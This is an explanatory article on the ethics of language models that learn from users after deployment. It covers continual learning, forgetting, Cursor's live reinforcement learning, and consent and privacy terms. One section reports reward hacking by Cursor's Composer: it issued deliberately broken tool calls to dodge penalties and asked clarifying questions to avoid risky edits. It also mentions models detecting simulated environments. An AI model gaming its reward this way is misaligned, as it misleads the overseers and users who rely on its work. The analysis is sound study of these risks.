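# Ethical challenges of real-time learning in deployed language models

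## What does it mean for a deployed language model to learn in real time?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. Companies normally train a model and freeze it before release, so every user gets the same model. In real-time learning, a deployed system's behaviour instead changes because of its own use, continuously or in cycles of a few hours, with no named release to mark the change. Computer scientists treat the subject as part of continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning as new data arrives.

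Real-time learning raises ethical problems because what a system learns from some users can affect others. A user who corrects a chatbot may not know that the correction will alter the system, and other people may get different answers as a result. The developer's safety tests describe the system as it was at release. If it later does harm, the developer, the company that deployed it and the users who taught it can each blame the others.

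### Weights, training and the freeze

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its replies, and a large model has billions of them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how the weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually then train the model further, using human ratings to guide how the weights change (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Much of a model's behavior, including its refusal of dangerous requests, comes from this later training.

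In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez describes the usual life of a model as a sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the developer stops updating the model's weights. Testers therefore examine the same model that users get, and the test results hold until the developer replaces it. Telling a frozen chatbot that it did well does not change its weights.

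Keeping a deployed model's weights fixed also helps protect it. Transformer points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily push a model into racism (Microsoft's chatbot Tay, in 2016, is the usual example), and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training after enough updates.

### Where a correction goes

When a programmer tells a coding assistant that their team uses tabs, not spaces, the system around the model determines what happens to that information. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) distinguishes a frozen system from three levels of continual learning, based on what changes.

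A frozen system, as they define it, handles each query independently. The correction affects only the reply to the message that contains it. If the programmer asks for another function a minute later, the spaces may well come back.

At the in-context level, the application keeps the earlier turns of the conversation and resends them to the model with each new message. The correction is then in the context window, the text that the model processes at one time. It affects one user in one conversation and lasts until the session ends. Nearly all chat products have at least this level of learning.

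The storage-based level leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a place outside the model where the system can write things down. The assistant saves a line such as "this team indents with tabs", which later sessions load into the context window. The note lasts until somebody deletes or replaces it, and it affects everyone who shares the store, whether that is one programmer or the whole team. The memory features of commercial chatbots belong to this level, as do the files that an AI agent edits for its own later use. Transformer compares such a system to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

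In parameter-based learning, a correction asking for tabs instead of spaces becomes training data, and an update changes the weights so that the model is slightly more likely to use tabs. The weights don't store this preference as a readable sentence. The change lasts until later training undoes it, and it affects everyone whose requests run on those weights, including teams that prefer spaces. A single correction would rarely make a visible difference, but a few thousand similar ones might.

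Pacchiardi and colleagues describe all four cases with one formula. Let z be the system's internal state, which can include the conversation so far, the stored notes and the weights, and let x be the user's input. The system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), so the probability of each possible reply depends on both z and x. In a frozen system z never changes, so the same x always gives the same probabilities. In a learning system z depends on the session and the turn, so the same x can give different probabilities for two users, or for one user on two different days.

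The levels can be combined, and some designs fall between them. Google's Titans architecture, published in December 2024, runs a small memory module beside a large core model. The module's weights change during use whenever the input differs from what the module predicted, while the core model's weights stay fixed. Titans would store the tabs correction in the module's weights, which exist for this purpose.

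Writers also disagree about what counts as learning. Barez reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treats memory features as a kind of lookup, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues count both. Most people use "frozen" more loosely than either level scheme suggests, for any released model whose weights stay fixed and which carries nothing over between sessions. The narrow definition of learning makes sense for engineers, because deleting a stored note is easier than reversing a weight change. The wider definition seems better for users, because stored memory can change what a system later tells them just as surely as training can.

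### Shared learning, private learning and ordinary updates

Storage-based and parameter-based learning can each run separately for every user or centrally for all of them. A company can keep one store of notes for its entire staff, for example, and a developer can give each customer some private weights through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that trains a thin layer of extra weights on top of a frozen base model. One such layer takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video, according to Transformer. With its own layer, the programmer's team could have the model learn to use tabs without changing how it indents code for anyone else.

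Shared and private learning raise different ethical problems. Shared learning lets one group of people change the replies that strangers receive, and it requires some resolution when two groups want opposite things. Private learning avoids both problems, but copies that started out identical become different as they are used by different people for different tasks, so a developer with ten million private copies no longer has a single model to test.

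Real-time learning also differs from the much older and more common practice of training the next version of a model on chats with the current one. Barez describes that practice as a series of discrete phases in which the developer collects feedback, trains a new version on it, evaluates the result, and only then releases it. No version learns while users are talking to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore exclude new releases and one-off fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples) from their definition.

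The user's words affect the weights in either case, so questions of consent and privacy apply to both. The two cases differ in speed and in how much chance a person has to inspect a finished version of the model before the public gets it. The boundary between them is a matter of degree. The coding tool Cursor, which retrains on its users' behaviour in cycles of hours, still produces separate checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), but this leaves far less time for inspection than a release every few months.

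### Why developers want it, and what forgetting costs

A frozen model goes stale. Barez imagines an assistant called CodeBot whose training ended in January: it has no information about a software library released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. The standard cure is to train again on the old data plus the new, which is slow and very expensive. Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, in *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of a research seminar held in October 2025, call the habit of retraining from scratch unsustainable. (A foundation model is a large model that serves as the base for many uses.)

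Researchers and commentators disagree about how badly the AI industry needs continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" for anyone hoping to build general intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continual learning is mostly an appealing research puzzle, and that larger systems with longer context windows will give much the same result without it. Lambert may be right about capability, but companies still have a commercial reason to pursue it, since a product that adapts to its customers is easier to sell and harder for them to give up.

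The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that trains on new material can abruptly lose what it learned before. Psychologists described the effect in small networks in 1989 and 1990. It happens because each weight in a network contributes to many abilities, so changing it to improve one disturbs others. A lookup table avoids the problem because adding a new entry leaves the old ones unchanged.

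By default, nothing stops a model from losing old skills as it learns new ones. If L_new is the model's error on the new examples and L_old is its error on the old ones, a training step of size η changes the weights by −η∇L_new, where the gradient ∇L is the direction in which an error L rises fastest. To a first approximation, that step changes the old error by −η(∇L_old · ∇L_new). If the two gradients point roughly the same way, the product is positive and the old skill improves along with the new one. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old error rises. Because the step is calculated from L_new alone, it does not correct for that rise.

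Developers have partial remedies. They can mix old examples in with the new, which puts L_old back into the sum. They can train only LoRA layers and leave the base model unchanged, which works for small adjustments but poorly for large new skills. They can also avoid weight changes altogether and rely on long context windows and stored documents. Each remedy gives up some of the model's ability to learn new things (plasticity) to help it keep old ones (stability). Researchers call this tradeoff the stability–plasticity dilemma.

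It is less clear how serious forgetting is in today's largest models. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. The seminar participants treated the effect of scale as an open question and asked for systematic studies. One of them, Joost van de Weijer, reported catastrophic forgetting in image generators even after very small updates. Christopher Kanan argued that minimising forgetting is the wrong goal, and that developers should instead maximise retained and transferable competence per unit of computing. Martin Mundt, who had trained language models on 250 years of books containing outdated facts and social attitudes, noted that models should forget some knowledge.

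Part of the trouble is that lost abilities are hard to detect. The classical method is to retest every earlier task, but a foundation model has too many abilities for that. According to Kanan and colleagues, evaluation can easily cost more than the update. A model could therefore lose an ability without its developer finding out.

Refusal is the ability whose loss raises the most ethical concern. An update alters the same weights that make a model decline to help with malware, and Barez observes that nothing separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". An assistant trained heavily on what satisfies programmers could therefore lose its caution, just as it might lose its ability to speak French. This risk is inferred from how neural networks work and has not yet been observed in a deployed product.

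### How the debate arose

The idea of teaching a machine after building it is as old as AI research. Turing (1950) suggested that engineers program a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult's. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely. RLHF rests on the same principle. Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he compared this to the United States Constitution. In a modern model, training changes the weights while the training procedure stays fixed. Turing added, without apparent concern, that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil.

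Nine years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported a working example, a computer that could learn in 8 or 10 hours of play to beat the person who had written its program. This troubled Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) described machines that stop from time to time, review the record of past games, and resume play with new weightings. He wrote that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

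He worried more about time than malice. People can in principle understand and correct any machine, but if it works faster than they do, they may correct it too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned before finding the spell to stop the broom. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, the historian Hong (2004) treats the article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines.

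Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote.

Samuel was right that no new will had appeared. But he wrote in his abstract that the correct weightings were "unknown and unspecified" when the program began. He had supplied a method for finding them, and the rest came from the games. The real disagreement was whether someone who specifies a method is therefore responsible for whatever it finds, and the exchange left this open. Samuel's formula is even harder to apply to a model that learns from the public, because much of its input comes from people who never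 meant to program anything.

Researchers in several largely separate fields later took up the problem. Philosophers in machine ethics asked whether anyone is to blame when a machine does harm through something it learned after its makers released it. Specialists in medical software faced the problem in practice with diagnostic programs that adapt in use. Vokinger and colleagues, whom Pacchiardi and colleagues cite as forerunners, called for monitoring after approval and for standard tests while learning continues. AI safety researchers approached the problem through testing, and some now want to evaluate the whole path that a system's behaviour may take. Lawyers and regulators had built their rules around a distinction between developing a product and deploying it, which does not hold for a system that trains on its own users.

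## Which deployed models already learn from their users, and how?

The best-documented case is Cursor, an AI code editor. Its engineers have described retraining two models on users' behaviour every few hours. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that takes on whole coding tasks. All the performance figures for both models come from Cursor's own tests. Both are specialist models, and the large general chatbots apparently still run on frozen weights, with memory features built around them.

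### Tab and the price of an interruption

Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next change, runs every time the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough in its prediction, the editor shows it, and the programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward) that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. This gives Cursor a large amount of implicit feedback, which comes from what people do rather than from ratings they give.

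Cursor's engineers wanted Tab to make fewer bad suggestions, because these break a programmer's concentration. Sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next, and it is better to show nothing. The programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter for this. The filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

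To do that, Cursor needed a reward signal, a number for each action that training then pushes the model to increase. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

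The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. Showing nothing always earns 0, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion only above that threshold. Any other threshold t works the same way, with a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. By choosing these two numbers, Cursor decides how many wrong suggestions a programmer should put up with for each right one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

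The training method is a policy gradient. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means the Tab model. The model gives each possible action a probability and chooses partly at random. The algorithm then checks what reward each action earned, and adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Nobody has to supply the right answer. In symbols, if π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s, and R(s, a) is the reward, then the direction in which the average reward rises fastest is

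E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s, θ)],

where ∇ is taken over the weights and E is an average over the actions that the current model itself takes.

Because of that average, Cursor has to keep sending new models to its users. Once an update changes the weights, the existing logs cover only the old model's completions. If the old model mostly offered long completions and the new one favours short ones, the logs contain too few short completions to show reliably which ones programmers keep. Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint, records how people respond, and trains again, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round. This reverses the usual order of testing and release, because the company has to release each version to find out how users react to it.

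The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and people used the editor equally often, they suggest that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). So the gain was mostly that Tab made fewer bad suggestions. Programmers would presumably welcome that, but the figures don't show that Tab got better at writing code, or that the code they accepted was correct.

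A small team can copy the method, but has not yet done so with feedback from real users. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the developers of the open-source training framework RLinf, describes a coding plugin modified to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when ten seconds pass or the user makes a different edit. The team had too few real users to train on, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, graded each completion from 0 to 10. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 3,000 Python samples and tested it on 1,000 more. Its average score rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 scored by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. This was a laboratory experiment, and the gain may partly reflect biases in DeepSeek's grading, which was used for both training and testing.

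### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's model Composer reads files, runs terminal commands and edits code across a project. Cursor trains it mostly in simulation. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in the newsletter The Batch, Composer 2.5 began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor then trained it on more code and on simulated programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published on 26 March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well, but that simulating the programmer is much harder.

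Each cycle of live training starts with the version of the model currently in use. Software in the editor records how people respond to it, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from these interactions. Its data systems convert the responses into reward signals, which a training run uses to update all of the model's weights. Since the new version may be worse in some unexpected way, Cursor tests it for significant regressions, using the company's own CursorBench among other tests. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users.

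All this takes about five hours, so a programmer could start and end the day on different versions of Composer. As with Tab, the speed is meant to keep the training data close to the behaviour of the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that with older data, training would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. They add that even fresh data is noisy, and that progress needs large batches. This favours companies with a lot of traffic.

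Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old one. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are, and both are modest in any case. A 2% gain matters to a company that can repeat the process several times a day, though successive gains may not add up.

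### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Live training also produced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Cursor has described two cases in unusual detail.

One involved broken tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions in a fixed format, and sometimes an instruction is invalid. Cursor originally discarded these examples from the training data. If success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success on a hard task, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call was discarded and so carried no penalty, which is better than −0.6. Composer therefore learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

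Composer's reward worked much like Tab's. Cursor deliberately set up Tab's reward so that the model would avoid a penalty by showing nothing, but it accidentally let Composer avoid one by breaking its own tool call. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and used it "deliberately", but the behavior can be explained without intention, because training makes any behavior that avoids a penalty more common, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

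In the other, subtler case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask what an ambiguous request means before rewriting somebody's files. But the reward never discouraged further questions, and without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the rate, though they don't describe the new formula.

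### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because every step between the user's keyboard and the reward calculation may contain a flaw for the model to exploit. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be noticed. Cheating in a simulation produces a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will react badly if a model cheats them, so each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw.

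In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment. Its good behaviour in a simulation may then not carry over to real use. Training on real sessions removes that problem, along with the errors that come from simulating a user.

The argument by Jackson and colleagues assumes that reward hacking, the problem it is supposed to solve, doesn't occur. They write that a model that earns more reward must be a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture this.

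In one of Cursor's two cases, users may well have noticed the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the users' annoyance never affected training. In the other, any single user would have struggled to recognise the clarifying questions as a hack, because each question could look reasonable by itself. The pattern became visible only in the overall editing rate, which company staff were watching.

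Composer also typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a security hole may take months to cause trouble. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody read it carefully. Users may send fewer dissatisfied messages because the model has improved, because they have given up complaining, or because the model has become more agreeable, as ChatGPT did after the GPT-4o update of 2025. The people whose data passes through the finished software never get to accept or reject Composer's edits.

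Cursor expects some of this to change as agents take on longer jobs, because users will give feedback less often but on a complete result. That should help with failures a programmer can recognise at the end of a job. Live users are good at exposing cheating that quickly annoys them and that the company has chosen to record. For other kinds of cheating, Cursor still depends on its staff to check the right things.

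### General models in late 2026

No frontier laboratory (a developer of the most capable general models) appears to have released a model whose weights update from everyday use. Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, reports that researchers have not yet made such learning robust enough for today's large models. The most recent source, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026), starts from the premise that developers train language models once, freeze them and deploy them. Some insiders had expected faster progress. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, Transformer reported. Laboratories may have unreleased systems that come closer.

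Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, comes closest to being a counterexample. In February 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4.2 public beta with rapid learning AI model* (2026) described a "rapid learning" design that would keep improving during public use, and Musk asked people to send feedback. The company did not fully disclose how this worked. The updates that followed look like a fast version of the ordinary release cycle. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2 Update Released* lists better instruction-following and fewer invented facts among the changes in a numbered update. In August, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) described a named model that had gone through an extra training run, then training on worked examples, then reinforcement learning. User feedback may have gone into any of these, but only through a new release.

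It is now less certain whether Cursor's Tab and Composer train on live use. The clear public evidence for that practice dates from September 2025 and March 2026. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and on 30 November the product became Grok Build. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) covers the new name, a rewritten interface and the choice of models, but not whether this training continues. Cursor data has also reached a general model through a slower, periodic update. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, developers supplemented Grok 4.5 with Cursor coding data, but it isn't clear how much of it came from users' sessions.

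When a chatbot seems to learn about a user, it is usually relying on stored memory. If a user mentions a nut allergy in March, the assistant can save a note and leave almonds out of a recipe in June, although its weights haven't changed.

Businesses are building more elaborate versions. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose main business is turning a system's own experience into lasting improvements. Some of their systems revise an agent's written instructions after a failure, test the revision, and ask a person to approve it. Such changes are cheap to make, and people can read and reverse them. But the model must process the same notes again in every session, which adds running costs, so several startups want to compress frequently used information into the system itself. Gradient Flow expects weight updating to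 catch on first where traffic is heavy, the work is valuable and the feedback is clear. Cursor fits this description well, because programmers accept or reject its suggestions all day and can check whether the code runs.

Whether the large laboratories will follow depends partly on whether long context windows are enough. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, makes much the same case as Nathan Lambert that they may be. Human employees often need six months to become useful, and a context window might one day hold all six months of experience. The essay also describes a difficulty for laboratories that rely on simulation. Ordering an item online is easy to check, but a developer can't have a thousand copies of an agent practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would block them, and building realistic copies of websites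 takes a lot of labour. Real deployments supply that experience as a by-product, and the essay criticises laboratories for discarding it.

### Research on changing weights after release

Several research groups are trying to use this discarded experience. The system closest to real-time learning in the strict sense is OpenClaw-RL, from researchers at Princeton. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, one component answers the user while another scores the previous answer and a third updates the weights, so the model can change mid-conversation. A user who repeats a question is probably dissatisfied, and the system can turn that into a simple good, bad or neutral reward. A reply such as "You should have checked the file first" contains more information. The system extracts a hint from it, works out how the model would have answered with the hint, and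 trains the model to answer that way without the hint.

Much of what users type next is unrelated to the quality of the last reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) tests how a related method handles such messages. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4. Unrelated follow-ups like this produced a training signal close to zero in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, so the arithmetic question barely affected how the model would write emails. This helps protect against irrelevant messages, but less so against relevant ones that are mistaken or malicious.

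*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats it as the central problem of learning from logged conversations that a model can apply even good feedback too broadly. A user's message may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no sound basis for a lasting change. If one team wants tabs, the model should learn to use tabs for that team, and perhaps to check a project's existing style before writing code for anyone, without concluding that everyone wants tabs. The method tries to identify which changes each piece of feedback supports and to limit each change to the conditions where it applies.

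*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a repeating loop much like Cursor's. The developer deploys a model, collects records of its work, extracts general lessons from them, trains those lessons into the weights, and deploys it again. The paper describes a virtuous cycle in which better models generate better experience, but a bad lesson could presumably also produce worse records for the next round. *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026) studies a small model that learns from user feedback while in use, and examines when such a model decays. It also cites BlenderBot 3, a 2022 chatbot that predates Cursor's products and that its creators described as a deployed agent that continually learns.

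Other researchers are redesigning the model itself. In test-time training, a model runs small training steps on the input it is processing, so some of its weights change as it works. Google's Titans, which has a small memory module, uses this approach. Its successor, a prototype called Hope, is based on Nested Learning, a framework that treats a network as a set of learning processes running at different speeds. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains that fast parts handle the immediate context and slower ones pick up stable patterns, while the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. In Google's tests, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, and did well at finding single facts in long documents. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said that the results do not solve forgetting. He also sees a practical obstacle in that businesses trust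 models with static weights because what worked yesterday should work today.

Fan and colleagues go furthest in removing the developer from the process. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model diagnosed a weakness and edited the weights behind it, without calculating gradients or doing a training run. This raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. The model also repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's accuracy on six image benchmarks from 7% to 70%. A 2-billion-parameter model made no edits. The procedure needs only an open model and some hours on one graphics processor. The experiment took place in a laboratory and used graded problems, not user feedback, so it is still far from a deployed chatbot that edits itself in response to users.

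Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik want future systems to manage more of their own learning. In their March 2026 paper, summarised in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026), they observe that human experts currently choose the data, design the training and rebuild a model when it fails. They propose a controller, System M, that would decide what to pay attention to and when to learn from observation or from action. They acknowledge that such systems might behave in unexpected ways. At Cursor, engineers still did much of this work. They chose the reward, noticed through monitoring that Composer was putting off risky edits, and changed the reward formula.

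## Have people agreed to their conversations changing the model?

In most cases, people have accepted terms that allow their conversations to change the model, which is much weaker than consent. The large chatbot companies train on ordinary users' conversations unless those users opt out, and on business customers' conversations only if the customers opt in. Nearly all of these companies use the conversations to train later models periodically. Cursor is the exception, because it could update Composer within hours.

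### What consent requires

Rules for medical research and for personal data set roughly the same requirements for consent. Whoever wants consent has to disclose what they plan to do, and the other person has to understand it and be free to refuse. The consent has to cover a specific purpose, and the person must be able to withdraw it later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a clear action, so a box the company ticked in advance doesn't count.

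These conditions suit an operation or a drug trial, where a doctor can explain beforehand roughly what will happen, but they fit a learning loop badly. Suppose a programmer deletes a suggestion from Composer. Cursor can tell her in advance that it trains on what users do, but not what the model will learn from her deletion, because that depends on the reward formula and on what everybody else did in the same few hours. Cursor couldn't have warned users that Composer would learn to put off risky edits, because the company itself found out only afterwards.

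A programmer who deletes bad code written by the model may not realise that she has given feedback, because deleting bad code is part of her job. Someone who presses a thumbs-down button can guess that their opinion was wanted. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can in practice isolate the effect of one piece of training data, so the programmer would have little basis for judging the risk even if she considered it.

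The requirement of a specific purpose is even harder to meet. "Improving our models" could mean improving code completion, building a companion chatbot, or automating a programmer's job. A programmer might gladly help with the first but not the last. A company that trains continuously has an honest reason for the broad wording, since it doesn't yet know what it will want from the data next year, but that means the user can't know what she is agreeing to.

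How voluntary consent is depends on what people lose by refusing. Some companies do fairly well here. GitHub, which runs the Copilot coding assistant, promises that people who opt out of training will keep all of its AI features. An employee whose manager chose the tool is less free to refuse, although companies usually don't train on data from business accounts.

Users can easily withdraw consent for future conversations by changing a setting, but undoing the use of past ones is harder. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and Cursor repeats this rule in its terms. Whether a company could remove what the model has already learned is both a technical and a legal question.

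Stored memory meets the conditions more easily than weight updating. For example, a user may be able to read an assistant's note about her nut allergy, delete it, and expect it to affect only the replies she receives. This holds only if the company doesn't also train on the notes. Whether companies do so is one of the questions King and colleagues raise about chatbot memory.

### What the companies' terms allow

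King and colleagues at Stanford collected 28 documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to find the notices users would see. They coded the documents by hand, mainly against California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding. They did not use language models for the analysis because they considered the models unreliable.

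All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is a notice in its Nova chatbot, since its written policies didn't mention AI training. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Meta gave no clear way to do so. The study lists an opt-out for Google in its summary table, but its text describes Google as having no clear one. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but kept those read by human reviewers for three years.

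Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, although children cannot legally consent. Google did ask users aged 13 to 18 to opt in first. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training.

It took a research team to establish all this. OpenAI spread the relevant terms over at least six documents, and King and colleagues found that companies usually email customers about big changes to the main policy but not about changes to the pages beneath it. Even a careful reader learns only what a company reserves the right to do, because a phrase such as "may use" doesn't show how many chats are used for training. Some of these terms have probably changed since May 2025.

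Anthropic changed its terms while the study was under way. Until then, it had trained on chats only if users opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced on 28 August that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose by 8 October whether to allow training in order to keep using Claude. Anyone who allowed it also agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The change covered new chats and any old ones that the user resumed, so a user who allowed training and resumed a long conversation about a divorce could add it to the training data.

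Users who agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats may not have meaningfully consented. Anthropic showed the choice to every user, which is better than a setting that nobody sees. But ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training toggle, already switched on. A user in a hurry could have clicked "Accept" without deciding whether to allow training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes the arrangement as opt-out and adds that Anthropic may still process some content from users who refuse.

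GitHub made a similar move on 24 April 2026, when it began training on data from individual Copilot plans unless users opted out. Anyone who had already refused to share data for product improvement remained opted out. The data GitHub may collect includes code around the cursor, file names, and suggestions that the user accepted or modified, so it covers implicit feedback as well as text. GitHub promises not to use private repositories "at rest", but when a programmer uses Copilot in a private project, the code that Copilot processes can be used for training. GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside AI model providers.

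Cursor's terms matter most for real-time learning, and they are hard to reconcile. In its *Privacy Policy*, Cursor promises not to train on what users submit or what the model suggests unless a security check flags it, the user reports it, or the user has "explicitly agreed". Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor won't train on customer data if a setting called Privacy Mode is on, but may train on prompts, code and "editor actions" if it is off. Those actions would include users accepting or rejecting suggestions, which Composer learned from.

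The two documents are consistent only if leaving Privacy Mode off counts as explicit agreement. Whether it does depends on how Cursor asks users. *Privacy mode settings don't show until you log in*, a complaint on Cursor's user forum, describes data sharing as on from installation, with no way to change it before logging in. This is one annoyed user's account, and the sign-up process may have changed since.

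Business customers don't face the problem. *Cursor*, guidance from Defra, the British environment department, explains that business accounts have Privacy Mode on by default, while people on Free and Pro plans choose for themselves. So the model presumably learned mostly from individuals, and companies got the improved model without contributing to it. King and colleagues found the same division among chatbots and call it a two-tiered system.

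### Other people in the prompt

Users can agree only on their own behalf, but their prompts often include information about other people. Someone might paste in an email from her sister and ask for a tactful reply, or a manager might ask for help with an employee's poor review. The sister and the employee have seen no pop-up and have no account in which to change a setting. Cursor acknowledges in its privacy policy that users may submit personal data and warns that the model's suggestions may reproduce it.

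Sometimes a user's employer hasn't agreed to the use of its data for training. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval. The university evidently doesn't think a programmer who clicks "accept" can permit training on code she doesn't own.

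Removing names offers only limited protection. King and colleagues argue that the details of a chat can identify someone even without a name, and that models can infer facts about people who have never used them. They also cite reporting that contract workers who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations routinely saw identifying information. A developer could filter out bystanders' details before training, but it would first have to recognise them, and a private fact such as the sister's illness looks much like any other sentence about illness.

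### Lee Luda

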